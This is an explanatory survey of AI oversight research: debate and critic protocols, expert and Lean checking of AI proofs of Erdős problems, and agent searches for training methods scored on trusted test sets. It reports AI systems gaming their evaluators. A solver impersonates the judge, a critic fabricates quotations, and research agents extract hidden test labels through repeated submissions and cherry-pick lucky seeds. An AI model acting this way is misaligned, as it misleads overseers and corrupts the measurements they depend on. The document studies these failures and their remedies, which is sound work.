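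A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. The gpt-oss pairing met neither condition. Its critic was slightly worse at this than the judge working from the answer alone. The share of the judge's correct verdicts that involved any checking of its own fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% with a critic. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, but a developer can test both conditions before deployment.

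Where the critic helped, adding rebuttals brought no further benefit, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99% of the time. One independent critique of each answer may therefore be enough for choosing among existing answers.

### Training against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a weaker judge's verdicts to train one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted on each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

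Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

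The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. Limits of up to 150 words worked, though they can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured objections, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

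Rebuttals helped here when the judge was especially weak, but not with the normal judge. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then won by inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. When the solver could reply, its final accuracy rose almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply.

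### Human judges and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate between rival answers in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known topics such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

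The study collected 507 human judgments across five set-ups. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so losing its false beliefs would have produced about half of the gain. It made 38 correct choices out of 92 at first and 53 at the end, and 53 is too few to show that its final accuracy is better than guessing. The consultancy group started ten points higher and had less to correct. In a knockout among eight answers, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time in each match would pick the right answer 19% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

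Combining people's votes helped. When the researchers weighted votes by each person's stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence also helped predict whether an individual judge was right. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. A pipeline could accept their verdicts and send the other cases to an expert.

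AI judges started with much more knowledge, and their results were mixed.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from training, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon a right answer. After debate, Gemma, a very small model, was about as accurate as guessing. In other tests, the researchers instructed the AI judges to start with a false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. Some of these judges may simply have been following the instruction.

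### How debate can choose wrongly

If both debaters argue for wrong answers, the judge will pick a wrong answer. This problem could not show up in the October study because one of its two statements was always true. The original protocol partly addresses it by letting the debaters choose their own answers. If debater A names a poor holiday destination, B can win by naming a better one, so competition can bring a good answer onto the list, but only if at least one debater can find it.

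When neither can, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. But if the judge is too generous, agents will claim ignorance about everything. A pipeline with a fixed list could instead have a critic challenge the winner of the debates, and return nothing if the judge then rejects it.

A debater can also win with a false answer by being more persuasive. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, because training rewards that answer. The usual reply is that an honest opponent has to expose only one flaw. The experiment with the weakened judge partly supports this, because letting the solver reply undid much of the damage from the critic's bluffs. But the solver's replies also filled up with capital letters and accusations.

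Another result from Kenton and colleagues is more worrying. They used the correct answers to train a critic, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. A debater that can identify the right answer can therefore still fail to get the judge to choose it.

A judge is better protected when the disputed point is settled by a check that doesn't depend on the debaters' arguments, such as running a program. In the digit experiment, the agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. Using several judges is less dependable. In the October study, discussion among seven copies of one AI model slightly lowered accuracy, while discussion among seven varied judges raised it from 58% to 64%.

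Finally, both debaters may miss the same mistake, particularly when one model plays both parts. Neither then disputes the faulty step, so the judge has no reason to examine it. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics mostly erred in this way, by endorsing wrong answers. Pairing different models may help, but AI judges from different developers share many errors, and debaters might too.

Training gives each debater a reason to find flaws that the other has missed, but it will find them only if it tries enough arguments. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that a safety case built on debate needs evidence that training has converged and that the models have not held back from exploring better strategies. No existing method provides this evidence for large models. A trusted verifier can check some undisputed steps at random,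 but 20 such checks will miss a single flaw in a 100-step argument 80% of the time.

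## Asking experts to check AI solutions to 700 Erdős problems

A Google DeepMind project from December 2025 counted, in unusual detail, how many AI-written answers people had to read to find a useful one. It used problems associated with Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who posed a huge number of questions, some much harder than others. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 700 as open at the time.

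The project team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems over eight days. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so each proof needs a separate check. The table shows how the team narrowed down the answers, as reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | Who judged | Answers left |
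|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | | 700 |
| Automatic check | Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Quick reading | Mathematicians, mostly from other specialties | 27 |
| Close study | Specialists, some from outside the team | 13 |

The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers, and 137 of these were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid proofs, but they relied on a reading that Erdős did not intend and that often made the problem trivial. Only 13 answered the intended question, so people graded about 15 answers for each useful one. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The other four results were apparently new, or one for every 50 graded answers, but the team's experts thought that none merited a research paper by itself.

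Aletheia's verifier was a weak filter. Of the answers that it passed and people graded, 63 (31.5%) were valid proofs under some reading of the problem. Those 63 were 9% of the 700 attempts, so even if the verifier rejected no valid proofs, its approval multiplied the odds of validity by less than five. More attempts by the same agent would not have made the accepted answers more reliable, because the verifier's false acceptances limited their reliability.

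### What the quick reading may have discarded

The quick reading saved the specialists a lot of work because they had to study only about two answers for each useful one. But the team prioritized speed at this stage and accepted that some judgments would be less reliable. For example, a reader from another specialty may reject a correct proof because a step looks unjustified.

Even careful readers disagreed about such steps. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, which became the most interesting of the four new results. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because it justified an important step only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a proof from another run instead. If the fifth had been the only reader, the project might have lost this result.

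Specialists could estimate such losses by rereading a random sample of the 185 answers removed in the quick reading, but a small sample would give only a rough estimate. If they reread 30 and found nothing useful, the full 185 could still contain as many as 16 useful answers, at 95% confidence, which is more than the 13 the project found.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro soon produced solutions to at least four of the other problems (205, 401, 728 and 729). Aletheia had either failed to solve these or produced solutions that one of the filters discarded.

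### Why checking the proofs was not the longest step

The longest and hardest step was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. A reader can check a proof mostly from its text, but a search for earlier solutions has no clear stopping point, because a solution may appear under a different name or as a special case of a more general theorem.

For example, problem 1089 is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realized that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Nine solutions once appeared to be new, but that number fell to four as the team and outside experts found earlier work. None of the nine was ruled out because of a mathematical error.

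Feng and colleagues also searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied the solutions it seemed to have rediscovered. This search cannot rule out copying, because a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without citing it, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Recovering the intended meaning was difficult because mathematicians use some terms in several ways. "Convolution", for instance, can refer to different operations, and nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's website. In other cases the written problem was wrong. Problem 75 is about infinite graphs, and the website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had left out a condition on the size of the graph. The team learned this from outside experts only after Aletheia had correctly solved the problem as written.

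An expert could instead check each problem's wording before the AI attempts it. With a single attempt per problem, this would have taken more work, since the team would have checked 700 statements instead of the 63 that received valid proofs. Checking first is more efficient when the AI makes many attempts per problem, because one correction applies to every later answer.

### A proof checker as the trusted verifier

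Proof checkers can verify each step in place of a person. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, requires a proof to spell out every step in a form that a small program called the kernel can check.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for difficulty and interest, and judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget and a 72-hour limit, and had to produce a complete formal proof or disproof.

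A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. Four other models resolved none. At this success rate, a resolution costs about $10,000 in computation on average. The five models made 340 attempts in total, and no mathematician had to read the 338 that failed.

A model under pressure to succeed might try to trick the checker by proving a slightly different theorem, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. A program called Comparator guards against this by compiling the submission in isolation, comparing its statement and definitions with a trusted copy, allowing only Lean's standard axioms, and running the whole proof through the kernel again. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment, but these are the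 same for every proof.

Because almost no incorrect proofs are accepted, further attempts can resolve more conjectures without making the accepted proofs less reliable. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more conjectures. For two of these, only one of three attempts succeeded. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computation, or more than $44,000 for each of the five resolved conjectures. The 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures resolved none of them.

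### What formal checking leaves to experts

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. In FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the statements came from a public library and an AI system translated the other 18 into Lean. Bloom reviewed every translation, and where the library had several versions of a problem, he chose the one that represented it best. Reviewing a statement once settles its meaning for all attempts at that problem.

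An earlier project shows how much depends on this choice. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the 353 were formal statements, including parts and variants of problems, and the nine resolved statements came from seven problems. All nine formal proofs were valid, but only four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved. The answer to another depended on what the problem meant by "density", and it remains open under one of several definitions.

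Formal checking also leads to false rejections. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument uses known theorems that Lean's main library lacks. The benchmark may therefore substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability. Some research questions cannot even be stated using the library's definitions.

A formal proof can also be hard to understand. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI system's solution that at first existed only in Lean, so a mathematician wrote a readable version with help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand. Bloom has sketched the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's five solutions but considers the sketches placeholders until experts write full papers. Even with a formal proof, experts still have to search the literature and judge whether the result matters.

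### Choosing among attempts changes what a test measures

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. They knew the answers but had not yet published them. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this challenge, which was meant to find out whether AI could solve such questions "without an expert in the loop". The mathematicians did not specify whether an expert could choose the best of several attempts.

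OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment. Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia, which answered the same six questions. One version was right on four and the other on five, counting one answer that five out of seven experts accepted. Picking at random between the two answers to each question would have given 4.5 right answers on average. The team's preferred answers were right on all six. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) says that the team used its own expertise to pick these answers, and that selecting among attempts offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the AI's ability.

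The advantage depends on the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, an expert who can always pick out a correct proof from ten independent attempts raises the success rate to 89% without any change to the model. The higher figure measures coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, so someone who can't tell which proofs are correct would still succeed only 20% of the time.

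The organizers of First Proof had trouble telling how much of the work was the AI's own, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. So they ran the second round themselves. Four AI systems had one try at each of ten new problems, without human help. Thirty expert referees then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

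On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems received a passing grade. This is also a coverage figure, so a user with all four systems would need an expert to know which solution to trust.

Each of the 39 solutions had two or three referees, so checking them took at least 78 reports, or about 11 for each solved problem. By comparison, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117. The solutions were awkward to read because they tended to explain routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. Several solutions to one problem followed a published paper so closely that they reused its labels, without crediting it for the argument.

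### How far AI mathematics has moved since December 2025

The success rate of 13 out of 700 comes from one agent in one week of December 2025 and is a poor guide to current systems. By February, the two newer versions of Aletheia had got 9 of their 12 answers in First Proof right. The First Proof questions were more carefully stated, and 12 answers are too few for a precise comparison, but the improvement over 13 useful answers in 200 is large.

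Progress on harder problems came later in the year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reported that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, all of which had been open in August. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August.

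That release contained 722 manuscripts from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that about half were unverified when they came out. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify, an AI checker that Liu helped develop, found mistakes that the company's own model had overlooked in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. If unverified manuscripts needed as many referees as the First Proof solutions, checking the unverified half of the release would take more than 700 reports.

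In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. According to Liu, the proof was a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Reading it at 1,000 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would take more than 2,000 working days. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once the zeta function is defined.

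## Searching for training methods with AI agents and a trusted score

AI agents can now design a training method, write the code, run it and revise it with little help. A developer can have a team of agents produce hundreds of methods and keep the one whose trained model scores highest on a trusted test set. The developer scores every model with the same test labels, so scoring another model takes no new labels. But the guarantee for shared checks assumes that the candidates are fixed before anyone uses the labels, and these agents see each score before they propose the next method. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran two searches of this kind.

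### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The first search was about weak-to-strong supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, then used it to label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They trained a much larger model on these untrusted labels and, for comparison, trained another copy of it on correct labels.

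The larger model could simply learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. It may do better because it has already acquired much of the relevant knowledge in earlier training, so the weak labels mainly need to convey what the task is. The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

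Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the strong model is right 75% of the time after training on the weak model's labels instead, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The PGR would be zero if the strong model did no better than the weak one. An error of one percentage point in measuring the 75% changes the PGR by 0.05.

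Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. An extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward models.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

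Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, without the test labels. It proposed a method, trained the student and sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. The agents could submit any number of times, and they shared findings and code.

Some of their methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels that the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another estimated when the weak model was likely to be wrong, corrected its labels with the strong model's own judgments, and reached 0.78.

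The researchers gave each agent a different, vague starting direction, such as examining the model's internal activity or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. Their best result was then a little under three times the human baseline, or less than 0.7, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A few words in each prompt were enough to diversify the agents' work, whereas DivDis builds diversity into the training objective. More detailed guidance was harmful in smaller development runs, where agents did worse with a fixed workflow and much worse with a list of specific ideas written in advance.

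The researchers then tried two of the methods on other tasks, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging computer programs. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on programs.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within random variation. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore still be untested at that scale.

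### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without improving the training method. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model. On the programming task, agents worked out which AI model had written each program and which models tended to be correct. Some wrote tests and ran the programs to find the labels. Others trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest run and used it to train the next model.

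Agents extracted test labels from the server for the five examples they were least sure about. They changed the prediction for one example, resubmitted and checked whether the score rose or fell. With 1,000 test examples and a gap of 20 points, correcting a wrong prediction raises the PGR by 0.005, and changing a correct one lowers it by the same amount. Either result reveals the label, so 1,001 submissions would be enough to learn every test label.

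Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The test data included examples from different sources, but on mathematics and programming the shortcuts worked on those too. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The 0.97 is still probably somewhat too high, because the agents had queried that test set without limit. The results on mathematics and programming are better evidence that the best method works.

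### Why a trusted score weakens with reuse

A test set can lose its value even if nobody tries to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. They followed the common procedure of keeping attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training and test data, then combining the strongest. A classifier built from 500 attributes appeared to be over 63% accurate on the 10,000 test examples, because each attribute had passed the check partly by luck and combining them added these chance effects together.

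*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much an agent can learn from each score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and an agent submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The luckiest list scores about 55%. The agent then submits a new list that gives, for each example, the most common answer among the roughly 500 lists that scored above 50%. Those lists average only 51.3%, but the new list scores about 71% on the test set. It would still score 50% on new examples.

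In theory too, the number of labels needed for a fixed list of $m$ candidates grows only with $\log m$. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that if each candidate can depend on earlier scores and the server reports exact averages, the number must grow in proportion to $m$ in the worst case, so sharing labels across candidates loses its main advantage.

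Ordinary use of a score is often less damaging than the worst case. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a machine learning competition on Kaggle and found little overfitting to the public scores. They suggest that people who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best learn little about the labels. But other Kaggle competitions have had significant overfitting, and agents that extract labels one at a time are much closer to the worst case.

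### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use fresh labels for every candidate. For 1,000 candidates and an error of at most 0.05, a fixed list needs about 2,120 labels in total, while giving each candidate its own test set of that size takes about 2.1 million labels.

Another is to limit how much the agents learn. If all the feedback so far fits into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible histories, and so at most $2^b$ versions of the next candidate. Applying the union bound to all of them gives

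$$P(\text{score off by } t \text{ or more})\le 2^b\cdot 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Each bit of feedback therefore adds $\ln 2/(2t^2)$ to the number of labels needed, or about 139 when $t$ is 0.05. A score with three decimal places carries about ten bits, so ten submissions add roughly 14,000 labels and 1,000 submissions add 1.4 million. A strict cap on submissions limits the labels needed but gives the agents little to learn from. Wen and colleagues found that only very strict caps, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, stopped the gaming. With looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

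Blum and Hardt's Ladder method reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one percentage point, changing one prediction in 1,000 reveals nothing. However, agents also cannot see smaller improvements or tell a near miss from a complete failure. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which suggests that agents who share findings should also share one record of the best score.

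Thresholdout, from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, compares each candidate's score on an open dataset with its score on the hidden one. If the two are close, it returns the open score. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false gain.

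With a final hidden test, the developer instead lets the search overfit, then checks a few finalists on labels the search never used. Testing ten finalists takes about 1,200 labels, no matter how many methods the agents tried. But these labels cannot guide the search, and if every finalist fails, the developer needs new labels before testing another group.

The table compares the labels that guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence after 1,000 submissions.

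| Protection | Test labels | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels for each method | 2.1 million | Labelling work |
| One large test set, three-decimal scores | 1.4 million | Labelling work |
| Ladder, with one shared record | 500,000 | Small improvements are invisible |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of one | 7 million | Noisy scores, and answers can run out |
| Hidden test of ten finalists | 1,200 | No guidance during the search |

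The figures for the Ladder and Thresholdout come from conservative proofs and are much higher than needed in practice. In experiments, the Ladder withstood the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, and Thresholdout worked with 10,000. The hidden test still needs by far the fewest labels to check the final choice, and a developer can combine it with limits on feedback during the search.

### A follow-up on ten alignment failures

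*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, included a hidden test from the start. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each method could use one processor for about 30 minutes.

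The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples, so they could not extract labels by changing one answer at a time. For each failure, the evaluator used three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed on each. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. Another AI model read the code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.

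For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a hidden benchmark. Because Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they also tested the chosen methods with Petri, in which an AI auditor invents conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour. The methods reduced that behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

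Using several benchmarks was important. One team optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three teams that each optimized a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no progress on the others.

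Even with several benchmarks, the methods with very high scores did little or no better in audits than those with middling scores. For deception, the original model had a Petri score of 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winner lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. Only four methods were audited for each failure, so it is unclear how general this pattern is.

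The monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three for its failure, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

### Human ideas and lost abilities

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every failure, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

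The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods per failure. Each benchmark had about 200 examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 150 equally good methods had independent errors, the top scorer on a single benchmark would be about 9 points above its true score. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this effect, and so does any error the methods share.

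Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. On jailbreaks, teams that started with five different human ideas explored more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Varied starting points therefore do not always help as much as they did in the first experiment.

A method could also make a model safer by making it less capable, so the evaluator tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. All ten reported methods scored lower on instruction following, and five lost between 9.5 and 12 points. None of these drops led to a rejection, but a loss in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance.

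In longer runs on larger models, the agents worked on ten safety problems together, and the evaluator also rejected models that refused too many harmless requests. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but failed this check, and the best one that passed got 21.6. Without the check, the search would have chosen a model that was safer partly because it was less helpful.

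Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tested over 50 sets of training data and raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. Petri's score guided this search, so Petri could not independently confirm the result as it had for the smaller models.
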